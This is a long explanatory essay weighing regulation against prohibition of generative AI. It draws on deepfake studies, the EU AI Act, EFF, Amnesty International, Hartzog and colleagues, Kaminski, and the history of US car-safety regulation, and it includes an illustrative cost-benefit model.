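# Can the Harms of Generative AI Be Regulated Without Banning It?

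## What it means to regulate a harmful technology instead of banning it

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. People use it to write, illustrate, study and program. Critics blame it for harms that range from fake sexual images to the unpaid use of other people's work. Some want to ban it. Others would keep it legal but regulate it to reduce the harm, an approach called harm mitigation. Whether that approach can work depends on what the rules require, who must follow them and how closely each harm is tied to the technology itself.

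A shop can use an image model to make an advertisement, and a teenager can use the same model to make a fake nude of a classmate. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) searched Hugging Face and Civitai, two websites where people share adapted AI models. It found almost 35,000 downloadable versions tuned to depict a particular real person, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. People had built such versions from Stable Diffusion and Flux, two general image models, and had downloaded them about 15 million times in total since November 2022. Of 2,000 versions examined more closely, 96% depicted women, with no sign that the women had agreed. The study relied on the models' names, tags and descriptions and did not generate any pictures, so its figures measure how easy it is to get such a tool, not how many fakes people have made with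 it.

UNICEF, in *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. (A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that passes for the real thing.) In some of the countries, the rate was one child in 25. UNICEF modelled the total from what children reported in household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In June 2026, two boys faced charges over AI-made exploitative images of girls at a school in Edmonton, Canada, according to The Canadian Press, in *Boys charged after exploitative images of girls at Edmonton school created* (2026).

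### The technology and its supply chain

Older AI systems mostly did one job. A bank's credit-scoring model, for example, learns from past loans to predict who will repay. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) calls such systems predictive and explains that developers build generative ones differently. They train the model on a generic task, using a vast body of material. A language model learns to fill in missing words, and many image models learn to remove noise that the developer has added to pictures. The model thereby acquires an internal representation of its material, which lets it write a children's story, draft a contract or debug a program, although nobody trained it specifically for any of those jobs. Regulators know what a credit-scoring system is for, but they have no such starting point with a general model, because the risks of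 a children's story have little in common with those of a contract.

Several parties are involved between the training of a model and the harm, and the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, names two of them. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the European Commission's example, a company that develops CV-screening software is the provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer. Because of the exception for personal activity, a teenager who makes a fake nude at home is not a deployer, so the Act's duties on deployers do not apply to him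 and other laws have to cover what he does.

Host platforms are a further link. Some, like Civitai, host the models. Others, like social networks, host the pictures that come out of them.

A lawsuit in Tennessee involves most of these parties. Huo (2026) reported in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that three teenagers had brought a class action against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that its model powered an app that someone used to make sexual images and videos of them. According to the complaint, as reported by the Nashville radio station WPLN, the user took some of the photographs from a yearbook and social media, and xAI deliberately licensed its technology to app makers, often abroad, so that it "could attempt to outsource the liability". If these allegations are true, a legislator who wanted to prevent similar cases could target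 the company that trained the model, the company that sold the app, or the person who typed the request.

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a guide for American lawmakers, describes an even longer chain, with seven stages from chip makers to end users. It uses "deployer" for a firm that builds an application on someone else's model. Under EU law, that firm is also a provider because it puts a system on the market under its own name.

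How much control the first company keeps depends on how it releases the model. With a closed model, users send requests to the developer's own servers, and the developer can filter the results or cut off an abuser. With an open-weight model, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. As Hawkins and colleagues explain, a common way to alter a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Training an add-on to reproduce one person's likeness takes as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Filters do little to prevent this, because the user can run the model without them. The same openness lets researchers and small firms adapt a model to their own purposes without asking permission.

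### The harms in dispute

Fake nudes are only one of the complaints. The main harms that the two sides argue over are these:

- sexual deepfakes, which show a real person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent;
- harm to vulnerable chatbot users, including teenagers whose families blame a chatbot for a suicide;
- deception, through fake pictures, voices and articles that pass for real ones;
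- the use of personal and copyrighted data, which developers copy from the web to train their models;
- the energy and water that data centres consume in training and running the models;
- loss of work to the machine, or of skill in people who lean on it too much.

Curl and Rozenshtein cover some of this list but leave out copyright and the environment, because their subject is harm from using AI, not from creating it. A rule about what people may do with a finished model can prevent a fake nude, but it comes too late to affect how the developer gathered the training data. Critics who favour a ban tend to give more weight to the harm from creating AI. Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), a blog essay by a former debate coach, sets out the arguments for banning and for regulating. Its case for a ban starts with web scraping and moves on to data centres before it discusses what chatbots tell users.

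### From no special rule to a full ban

Regulating generative AI and banning it are parts of one scale, which runs from having no laws specific to the technology to forbidding it. Each step toward a ban leaves less for companies and users to decide, and most of the steps in between have an example in a statute or a bill.

| Step | Example | Described by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special rule | A lawyer must check the cases in a court filing, whether they came from a legal database or a chatbot | Curl and Rozenshtein |
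| Liability | California's AB 316 stops a defendant from avoiding blame by arguing that the AI acted autonomously | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 makes large developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Design duties | The EU AI Act will require activity logs and human oversight in software that sorts job applications | European Commission |
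| Restricted uses | Illinois bans AI therapy chatbots | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Approval before release | Some legal scholars propose a licence for developers of the most advanced models | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Prohibition of a class of systems | A Tennessee bill would make it a felony to train a language model to provide emotional support | Curl and Rozenshtein |
| Prohibition of the whole technology | Amnesty International's call for states to prohibit generative AI built on unlawful web scraping comes close | Taggart Tech |

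The order is only rough, because a disclosure duty that covers every chatbot affects far more companies than a ban on one narrow use does, and a liability rule with ruinous damages could drive a product off the market without banning it.

Lawyers also sort rules by when they apply. Ex ante rules, such as compulsory safety tests, apply before harm occurs, and ex post rules, such as orders to take down an image, apply afterwards. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, is ex post in form, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm.

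Curl and Rozenshtein describe a trade-off between preventing harm in advance (ex ante rules) and responding after it occurs (ex post rules). Prevention is most valuable when the harm can't be undone or spreads too fast for a court to stop, like a deepfake in the last days of an election campaign. But it requires lawmakers to predict what people will do with a tool that has countless uses, and a wrong guess restricts harmless uses along with harmful ones. Waiting lets lawmakers and courts learn from real cases, but only after people have been harmed. The two approaches also place the initial burden on different people. Developers pay first for ex ante compliance and usually pass the cost on to customers. Under ex post rules, victims bear the loss until a court awards compensation, which can be slow and is never certain.

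A legislature can combine steps on the scale, and a ban on one use can be part of a mitigation policy. The policy is still mitigation rather than prohibition if the technology stays lawful for other purposes. The EU's ban on nudification tools, which are AI systems that make sexual or nude images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may still sell a general image generator for uses such as advertising, provided that it has adequate safeguards against such images.

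How narrow such a ban is depends on its wording. The Tennessee bill in the table covers training a model to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user". It appears to target companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. General-purpose chatbots also hold open-ended conversations and comfort people who are upset, so a court that read the clause broadly could apply it to most chatbots on the market.

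### The EU AI Act as a mixture

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is an example of risk regulation, meaning law that treats harms as risks to assess and reduce, usually on the assumption that people will go on using the technology. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the European Commission's summary divides AI uses into four levels of risk. At the top level, the Act prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, manipulative AI that causes harm and, since this month, nudification. The next level covers high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam marking and AI components in surgical robots. Providers of these systems will have to assess risks, document the system, keep logs and arrange for human oversight before selling it, though EU lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The third level carries transparency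 duties, such as making sure chatbot users know they are dealing with a machine and putting visible labels on deepfakes. The Act adds no rules for the remaining AI systems, which the Commission says are the vast majority of those in use. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie most chatbots, have separate duties. They must provide information about their models and training data, and must assess and reduce the wider dangers if a model is exceptionally capable or widely used. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from these providers, order corrections and issue fines.

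### Three positions

People who agree that generative AI does harm hold three broad views of what the law should do about it. Supporters of harm mitigation would keep the technology legal and write rules for it that fall between leaving it alone and banning it. Supporters of prohibition think the harms are too grave, or too deeply rooted in how companies build the models, for such rules to be enough. A third group would rely on existing general law, such as negligence, defamation, consumer protection and criminal law, and have existing agencies apply it to AI as they apply it to anything else. Wang and Barocas describe the disagreement between this group and those who see a new class of technology that needs new laws and perhaps a new agency.

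The positions overlap. Hardly anyone who wants new rules would give up the old ones, and a person can take a different view for a country than for a household or a software project. The Taggart Tech essay expresses a dislike of the technology and a refusal to use it, says organisations may reasonably forbid it to their members, and still argues that governments should regulate it rather than ban it. The Zig programming language project accepts no AI-written material, but its policy binds only its contributors, while a national ban would bind everyone in the country.

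The three camps disagree largely about how rules work in practice. They differ on which harms a law can remove without banning the tool, and on whether lawsuits, disclosure and restrictions on use change what companies and users do. They also disagree about whether earlier bans shrank harmful trades or moved them out of sight, and whether legislators can write rules before the technology changes again.

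## The case for reducing the harm and keeping the tool

A person can dislike generative AI and still want it to stay legal. Supporters of harm mitigation only need to show that a country does better by regulating the technology than by banning it, and they usually rely on four arguments:

1. Some uses of generative AI cause harm and others do not, and the law can tell them apart. The law should therefore restrict the harmful uses and leave the others alone.
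2. The harmless uses are valuable, and a ban would end them along with the harmful ones. A ban therefore has a cost that narrower rules avoid.
3. Many people would still want the technology after a ban, and suppliers beyond the law's reach would serve them without safeguards. A ban could therefore leave behind a smaller but more dangerous trade.
4. Nobody yet knows how large each harm is or which remedies work, and legislators can tighten rules as evidence arrives. They should therefore start with rules and keep a ban in reserve.

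Public health has a similar tradition. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* describes an approach that aims to reduce the harmful consequences of drug use rather than drug use itself, through measures such as syringe exchanges. This approach became prominent in the 1970s and 1980s in response to hepatitis B and HIV. The parallel with AI is loose, because a syringe exchange mainly protects the person who takes the drug, while generative AI can harm people who have never used it, such as a girl whose classmate makes a fake nude of her.

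### Restricting uses instead of tools

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that defends civil liberties online, complained in a 2023 essay that much of the debate proceeds "as if the tool itself were the problem". It said that lawmakers who think this way miss better laws, and its main example was privacy. A rule that stopped AI companies from collecting photographs from the web would leave every other company free to collect them. EFF would prefer a privacy law that covers all corporate surveillance, which would apply to AI too and would not go out of date with the next model. Against misinformation, it would first check whether the authorities have the resources to enforce existing laws on fraud and defamation. EFF maintains this position on its current page about AI, where it says that regulators should focus on who uses AI, what products they use and how they use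 them.

EFF is also wary of licences for AI models. It argues that large companies could easily meet the conditions while independent open-source developers might not, and that a free society would not let the government control access to printing presses. The comparison fits open-weight models, whose developers, like the maker of a press, never see what users produce. It fits closed models less well, because a law can require the company running one to refuse requests for fake nude images of real people without restricting who may use the model. EFF might still object, since it also opposes letting a central authority decide in advance what kinds of expression a tool may generate.

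In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, legal scholars Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) similarly advise regulators to target uses of AI and their impact. A rule for a general-purpose model as a whole must rely mostly on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. A rule based on computing power could miss a small bot that spreads misinformation but cover a large climate model. Such a rule also invites evasion, as happened when the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with the same commercial traits. The new crops fell outside the law, although they may be at least as risky.

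Wang and colleagues allow rules aimed at a technology when a rule about conduct would be impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its harms. Sexual deepfakes are one candidate. People can make them instantly, cheaply and in bulk, so requiring image generators to block them might work better than punishing each person who makes one. Another candidate is facial recognition, which some American states and cities have banned their own agencies from using. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating uses by default, but evidence about a particular harm can justify regulating the technology instead.

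Supporters of mitigation also disagree about how much new law they want. Barrington (2025), in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate*, argues that fraud, harassment and false information are old harms and that only their scale and speed are new. On this view, each industry's rules should cover the AI it uses, with drug regulators, for example, overseeing AI for drug discovery. AI products should also face standards, testing and product liability, as other risky products do. Barrington regards warnings that regulation will stifle innovation and free speech as one of the industry's tactics for avoiding it, though EFF gives similar warnings.

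### What a ban would cost, and who would evade it

The value of the harmless uses is easy to overlook because much of it is small and scattered. EFF says machine translation mainly let people read web pages they could not otherwise have understood, rather than displacing translators. Similarly, many AI pictures illustrate projects that would have had no pictures at all. The Taggart Tech essay argues that opponents of a ban can point to an immediate benefit only in software, and that the rest is a promise. That is too strict, since free translation is also an immediate benefit. But people who defend the technology by what it may someday do for science or prosperity are asking others to accept present harm for benefits that are only predicted.

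People who argue that a ban would push demand to unregulated suppliers usually compare it to narcotics bans. Taggart Tech puts the argument bluntly: "You can't name a ban that successfully stops a behavior". But a ban that only halves a harmful activity may still be worth having. Its value depends on how much of the activity ends and how much moves elsewhere, and the evidence on displacement differs from one ban to another. The design of the technology matters too. A government can order a large company to switch off a chatbot, but it cannot retrieve an open-weight model from everyone who has downloaded it. It also cannot bind other countries, and EFF warns that controls on open-source development in some countries may simply give developers elsewhere better opportunities.

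Taggart Tech adds that a ban would need an agency to enforce it, and that the same agency could instead set and enforce standards, as the Environmental Protection Agency does for pollution. Determined abusers would evade standards too, as a supporter of a ban can point out, because someone willing to download a forbidden model will also ignore a rule against making nudes with a legal one. Regulation has more influence over companies with lawful businesses, because they have something to lose by breaking the rules.

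### Whether rules can keep up with the evidence

The argument for starting with adjustable rules assumes that legislators will adjust them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing periodic review into a law from the outset, and they note that even supporters of computing thresholds expect the numbers to become outdated. A ban can also be temporary, as when Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023 and then let it return. While legislators wait for evidence, companies build businesses on the technology and customers come to depend on it, which makes a strict rule harder to pass. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski has criticised risk regulation for assuming from the start that the technology will be adopted.

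### A model of the choice

Simple arithmetic shows how these arguments fit together. The model below is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates of anything real.

Let B be the total benefit of generative AI to a country without special rules, and H the total harm, in the same units. Regulation removes a share m of the harm and costs c, which covers compliance, enforcement and any harmless uses that the rules block by mistake. The country is left with:

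Regulation: B − (1 − m)H − c

Under a ban, a share s of the use survives because some people evade the law, and enforcement costs e. The country is left with:

Ban: s(B − H) − e

Suppose that B is 100, m is 0.5, c is 10, s is 0.2 and e is 5. Regulation then yields 90 − 0.5H, and a ban yields 15 − 0.2H.

| Harm (H) | No special rule | Regulation | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 65 | 5 |
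| 100 | 0 | 40 | −5 |
| 180 | −80 | 0 | −21 |
| 250 | −150 | −35 | −35 |
| 300 | −200 | −60 | −45 |

Regulation is better than a ban until H passes 250, which is two and a half times the benefit. Between 180 and 250, the technology does more harm than good even under regulation, but a ban would still be worse because it gives up 80% of the benefit. Supporters of a ban therefore need to show more than that generative AI is harmful on balance.

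In general, a ban becomes the better policy when H exceeds

[(1 − s)B − c + e] ÷ [(1 − m) − s]

provided that the lower part of the fraction is positive. Regulation leaves (1 − m)H of the harm in place and a ban leaves sH, so a ban removes more harm only if s is below 1 − m. In the example, 0.2 is below 0.5. If half of the use survived the ban, or if the rules removed 80% of the harm, the ban would remove no more harm than regulation, and regulation would be better however large H was. Weak rules have the opposite effect. If they removed only 20% of the harm, the turning point would fall from 250 to 125.

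The model assumes that the use that survives a ban is as harmful and as useful per unit as use was before, which conflicts with the argument about unregulated suppliers. If a ban ended 80% of the benefit but only half of the harm, it would yield 15 − 0.5H, and regulation would be better by 75 at every level of harm. But the surviving use could also be less harmful per unit. A teenager who makes a fake nude because an app makes it easy may not bother to evade a ban. If 20% of the benefit survived but only 5% of the harm, the turning point would fall to about 167. The model also leaves out change over time, so it doesn't account for the possibility that rules improve. For example, m might rise from 0.2 to 0.5 after some years of experience.

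### The precedent of car safety

Cars are the standard example of a dangerous product that a government regulated instead of banning. The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the U.S. government to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. Nobody could sell a new car that fell short of a standard in force when it was built, and manufacturers had to give notice of defects. The government had to research how vehicle performance affected accidents and injuries, and it could amend or revoke a standard. Meeting every standard did not protect a manufacturer from lawsuits. The Act thus combined rules set in advance, liability and a way to learn from accidents, much as supporters of mitigation want for AI.

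The rate of road deaths fell by 80% after the law passed. It was 5.50 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), and an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). But the rate had already fallen by 77% between 1921 and 1966, and it fell faster before the law than after it, by about 3.2% a year compared with 2.7%. In the law's favour, progress had stalled before Congress acted, and the rate rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966. The trend alone is not enough to show what the law achieved.

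In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, Kahane (2015) used the agency's evaluations of each safety technology rather than the trend. These evaluations compared vehicles made just before and just after the technology's introduction. Kahane combined the results and applied them to records of fatal crashes. For example, among 1,000 unbelted drivers who died in head-on crashes in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121, and three-point seat belts would have saved another 369 if worn.

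By this method, safety technology made the average vehicle on the road in 2012 56% less deadly than the average vehicle in 1960, and it saved 613,501 lives over that period. Everything else, including better roads, faster ambulances, drunk-driving laws and a smaller share of young drivers, reduced the risk by 57%. Together, the two effects cut deaths per mile among people inside cars and light trucks by 81% (0.44 × 0.43 is about 0.19). Vehicle technology explains about half of that fall. The share due to federal standards is smaller, because Kahane also counted equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily or before a standard required it. Some of the credit also belongs to rules for drivers, since the only abrupt improvement in vehicle safety came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws prompted millions of people to fasten seat belts that had been in their cars for years.

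### Where cars and software differ

A crash test has a clear pass mark, and another laboratory can repeat it. Wang and colleagues explain that a general-purpose model is harder to test because it has no single task to measure, nobody can list all its uses, and small changes in how people adapt or prompt it can change the results. Regulators could test something narrower, such as whether an image generator refuses to undress a person in a photograph. But unlike a driver, who wants the seat belt to work, a user who wants a fake nude will look for a way around the filter.

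A developer also cannot recall copies of an open-weight model from other people's computers the way a carmaker can recall a defective car. According to Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, NHTSA came to rely on recalls after manufacturers and others challenged its rules in court. It lost so badly that by the mid-1980s it had largely stopped writing them. Standards can also take a very long time. NHTSA began work on a safety standard for electric vehicles in 1991, proposed one in 1998 and issued it in 2010, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*.

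Safety improvements can reach users faster with closed AI models than with cars. New safety equipment reaches the road only as people replace their old cars, which is partly why the average vehicle on the road in 1983 was only 13% less deadly than in 1955 by Kahane's index. The operator of a closed chatbot can change it for every user at once.

### When one person benefits and another is harmed

A total of benefits and harms does not show who receives which. EFF argues that for every AI image that takes a commission from an artist, countless others take away no one's living. Even if that is true, the artist gains nothing from the other images. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test in economics, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The test does not require the winners to pay, so a policy can pass it even if the losers are never compensated.

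The history of car safety makes the objection stronger. In Kahane's estimate, 99% of the lives saved were those of people inside cars and light trucks. Saylor, in *The Road to Transportation Justice*, argues that American regulators protected people who buy vehicles and neglected everyone else on the road. In 2003, a Senate committee heard that rollovers of sport utility vehicles and pickup trucks killed roughly 2,000 people a year, mainly the vehicles' own occupants, and that their collisions with smaller cars killed about as many. Congress ordered a rule on rollovers, and NHTSA required stability control on all new vehicles by 2011. For collisions with smaller cars, the agency accepted voluntary standards from the manufacturers. Pedestrians fared even worse. Their deaths rose by more than 50% in a decade, to over 6,500 in 2019, although NHTSA's researchers had identified the danger from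 vehicle design in the mid-1970s.

Generative AI could repeat this pattern. Companies have a commercial reason to make a chatbot safer for its subscribers, but the women in the fake images that Hawkins and colleagues studied are not the toolmakers' customers. A regulator that counted only harm to users would overlook the harm to these women.

Supporters of mitigation can respond that a legislature could give extra weight to harm that falls on people who did not choose the technology. Counting each unit of harm double lowers the model's turning point from 250 to 125. The legislature can also make the winners pay, through liability or compensation, and ban uses whose whole purpose is to harm someone, as the EU has done with nudification tools. Workers can bargain for protection too. EFF praised a Writers Guild of America West proposal that would leave a studio's AI-written script with no credited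 author and therefore no copyright, giving the studio a reason to pay a human writer.

A critic who refuses to trade one person's injury for another person's convenience would drop B from the calculation. That critic would still have to compare s with 1 − m, because a ban that many people evade can leave more victims than a rule that works. The comparison matters less to someone who thinks developers wrong people by unlawfully collecting their data to build the models, since no restriction on what users do afterwards can put that right.

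## The case for prohibition

Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) asks states to prohibit most of the large chatbots and image generators now on the market because of how their developers gathered the training data. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, asks American lawmakers to consider whether some AI systems should exist at all, and to prohibit only the most dangerous ones. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* argues that risk regulation takes the adoption of a technology for granted, but it does not call for a ban. Someone can accept Kaminski's criticism without supporting any ban, or support banning the most dangerous systems and still think that Amnesty goes too far.

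### Amnesty's argument from privacy

Amnesty starts from Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy. The treaty binds states, not companies such as OpenAI. But the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1988 that states must regulate how both public authorities and private bodies gather personal information. Companies also have their own responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, whatever national law requires.

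Posting information online does not end its privacy protection. The Committee holds that Article 17 can cover information in public areas, and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has written that sharing information publicly "does not render its substance unprotected". Someone who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to every later use of it.

Under human rights law, an interference with privacy must pass a three-part test. A clear and precise law must authorise it, with safeguards and judicial oversight. It must have a legitimate aim, such as national security. It must be necessary and proportionate, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim and the benefits outweigh the harm. An interference that discriminates fails automatically.

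Amnesty's main argument is about proportionality. Developers use automated programs to copy text and pictures from the web in bulk, collecting personal data without people's knowledge or consent. Amnesty compares this with facial recognition, whose developers usually build their face databases the same way. It has long held that indiscriminate mass surveillance is never proportionate, and it applies the same reasoning to scraping. Amnesty says scraping should count as unlawful if a developer does not disclose where its training data came from and has no process for keeping personal data out. The opt-outs that Google and Meta offer do not change its view, because they don't cover data the companies had already scraped.

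Amnesty extends its objection from the data to the product because, it says, most large commercial systems "cannot function without web scraping". If that is right, the violation happens before anyone uses the chatbot, so a company cannot repair it by adding a filter, and rules about use cannot prevent it. Amnesty therefore wants states to prohibit the product.

Amnesty's argument rests mostly on privacy, but it also accuses generative AI of discrimination. It cites an Australian study in which researchers asked OpenAI's image generator DALL-E for pictures of Australian pharmacists. About 70% of the pharmacists in the pictures were men and none had dark skin, although 64% of the country's pharmacists are women. In its conclusion, Amnesty extends the ban to systems with "demonstrated patterns of discrimination". That would be a very broad ground for prohibition, since Amnesty finds consistent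 bias across current systems. In its list of demands, however, Amnesty calls on states to prohibit only scraping and to stop particular deployments that create or worsen discrimination.

### Which products the ban would cover

The ban applies to "standalone" generative AI, which Amnesty defines as products that companies develop, deploy and market solely for their generative abilities, such as chatbots and image generators. It exempts products in which generative AI is only an added feature, such as an optional writing assistant in a word processor. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the privacy argument, because the assistant may run on the same model as a prohibited chatbot, trained on the same scraped posts and photographs. Amnesty separately demands that companies stop scraping personal data without consent. That demand has no such exemption, but it does not remove existing features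 from the market.

Amnesty's definition is also unclear about open-weight models. Amnesty describes standalone products as models that "come with their own front-end for direct use". Read literally, this excludes a model that people download without a front-end and run with someone else's software, as many Stable Diffusion users do. Yet Amnesty names Stable Diffusion and Meta's Llama among the tools it examined, and says its concerns apply to both open and proprietary systems. A legislator who copied the definition into a statute would need to specify whether it covers models used this way.

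The prohibition would not cover small language models if their developers avoid mass scraping. These models have fewer parameters and are often trained on data from a single industry. Amnesty sees them as evidence that companies chose to scrape, and that generative AI could have developed without mass scraping.

The definition of unlawful scraping matters even more. In its demands to states, Amnesty International defines it as the bulk collection of training data from the web "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". Its press release, *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems*, omits the condition about personal data. A company that scraped the web but kept personal data out could still sell a chatbot under the full definition, but not under the shorter one.

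Amnesty wrote to ten companies and summarised the replies of the five that answered. OpenAI came closest to addressing the main charge. It said it limits personal information in training, for example by excluding sources that aggregate large amounts of it, and trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about individuals. Amnesty did not verify these claims and said they did not affect its findings. But if they are accurate, they bear on whether OpenAI has the "protection" that the definition requires. Excluding the worst sources is some protection, though it falls far short of asking for consent.

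Meta cited its commitment to the UN Guiding Principles, said it did not have time to respond to each part of the analysis, and sent links to its policies and reports. Microsoft said an independent firm had assessed the human rights impact of its generative AI products, and Intel said it might not control every end use of its technology. Amazon said its data centres in Querétaro, a drought-stricken part of Mexico, would not need a continuing supply of cooling water. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Stability AI and VMware had not replied when Amnesty published.

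### Does the wrong require a ban?

If Amnesty is right that most large systems cannot function without scraping, supporters of harm mitigation can object that its ban would outlaw nearly every chatbot people use today, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The small models that Amnesty would allow tend to be specialised, so they could not replace a chatbot that both translates letters and fixes spreadsheets. A defender of the ban can respond that a company does not gain a right to other people's data by building something popular with it. That is a fair response to a company that complains about lost business, but a less satisfying one to users, who did none of the scraping.

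Article 19 of the Covenant that Amnesty relies on also protects the right to seek and receive information. Amnesty explains that a state may restrict this right only when the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Shutting down chatbots that people use to find information would restrict that right, so a state would have to show that no milder measure could protect privacy. Several milder measures are available. The state could order developers to filter out personal data, fine those that refuse, or set a deadline for developers to retrain their models on lawfully obtained data. If a developer missed the deadline, the state would have a much stronger case for taking its product off the market.

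Data protection authorities can also act against scraping under existing laws. In January 2024, Italy's authority formally accused OpenAI of violating the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. OpenAI replied that an exception to the consent rule covered its conduct. Someone who agrees with Amnesty about the law could therefore ask for tougher enforcement instead of a ban. EFF's proposed privacy law for all companies is another alternative, and it would also cover the word processors that Amnesty's ban exempts.

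Amnesty thus makes a better case for changing how developers collect data than for keeping chatbots off the market. Its proposed ban is also conditional under the full definition of unlawful scraping, since a developer that learned to exclude personal data could return to the market. Nobody knows how good or how expensive that developer's chatbot would be.

### Asking whether a system should exist

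Hartzog and colleagues, who published their essay in 2025, accept that AI systems have proven useful. Their complaint is that American policy has consisted largely of "half measures", by which they mean policies that are not forceful or decisive enough for the risks. Half measures tend to be procedural, narrow or hard to enforce. The essay identifies four:

- Transparency lets people look into a system, but it does not put things right when the system harms someone.
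- Technical improvement, such as removing bias, can make a system work equally well for everyone, and a company can still use that system to manipulate or misinform everyone.
- Self-imposed standards, such as ethics codes and advisory boards, become "guardrail theater" if nobody has the authority to change a design.
- Individual control, such as a right to refuse the use of one's data, asks each person to solve a problem that affects society as a whole. Thirty years of privacy law have convinced the essay's four co-authors that such control is an illusion in complex systems, and that designers can use it to steer people toward the choices a company wants.

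They do not want to abolish any of these procedures, which they call vital as parts of a larger programme. But they call them dangerous on their own, because the public and legislators may think the problem is solved. They say companies have already used similar procedures to reduce privacy and consumer law to box-checking. Most American state legislators are easily tempted by a ready-made procedure because they have short sessions, small staffs and many other subjects to deal with.

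Hartzog and colleagues trace the problem to two beliefs. The "Neutrality Fallacy" is the idea that an AI system is a neutral tool and that only its users do good or harm with it. They argue instead that developers should answer for the choices they make when designing a system. For example, an image generator that undresses people on request does so partly because its developer decided not to block such requests. The "Inevitability Narrative" is the idea that AI will spread whatever the law does, so legislators can only soften its effects. Hartzog and colleagues reply that "the toothpaste is never out of the tube", because people design and build these systems and can also regulate or prohibit them.

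Their remedies are less drastic than this language might suggest. They would impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality on companies. A duty of loyalty would stop a company from using its power against the interests of people who trust it, and a duty of care would require it to guard against foreseeable harm. They also favour design rules, liability for companies whose products help others do harm, and a right for injured people to sue. They reserve outright prohibitions for "the most dangerous designs and deployments". Most of this programme is a demanding form of harm mitigation, which falls between no special rule and a full ban.

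A supporter of mitigation can therefore agree with much of the essay, including its attack on neutrality, because one can regulate uses without believing that every tool is neutral. Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses as the default but still allow some rules for the technology itself. The essay conflicts more sharply with EFF's position, because EFF compares AI models to printing presses, which comes close to the view that Hartzog and colleagues reject, that tools are neutral.

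Half measures can also help legislators prohibit the most dangerous designs, because audits and incident reports help identify which ones those are. The EU offers evidence both that weak rules lead to stronger ones and that they take their place. Its lawmakers added the ban on nudification tools after the AI Act had come into force, so the original rules did not stop them from going further. But they also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which is the kind of weakness that Hartzog and colleagues warn about.

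The argument that generative AI is not inevitable is stronger for closed chatbots and unreleased models than for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Governments can still punish those who sell nudification services based on the downloaded models.

### What risk regulation takes for granted

In 2023, when the AI Act was still a draft, Kaminski observed that legislators in the United States and the EU were converging on risk regulation, a method borrowed from fields such as environmental law and product safety. Kaminski argues that a borrowed method comes with "policy baggage", the habits and problems it developed elsewhere. This baggage has four main items.

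Risk regulation is meant to fix a technology so that people can use it. Kaminski calls this attitude "techno-correctionist", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin. Suppose a company wants to sell a companion chatbot to 13-year-olds. Under a typical risk procedure, the company would list the dangers, add a message with a crisis helpline, test the message and document the result. No one would have to decide whether 13-year-olds should have such a companion.

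Risk assessments tend to leave out harms that are difficult to count. Road deaths suited risk regulation because officials could count them and compare cars with and without a safety device. Nobody has a comparable measure for the humiliation of a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her. Kaminski adds that the people risk regulation overlooks typically belong to marginalised groups.

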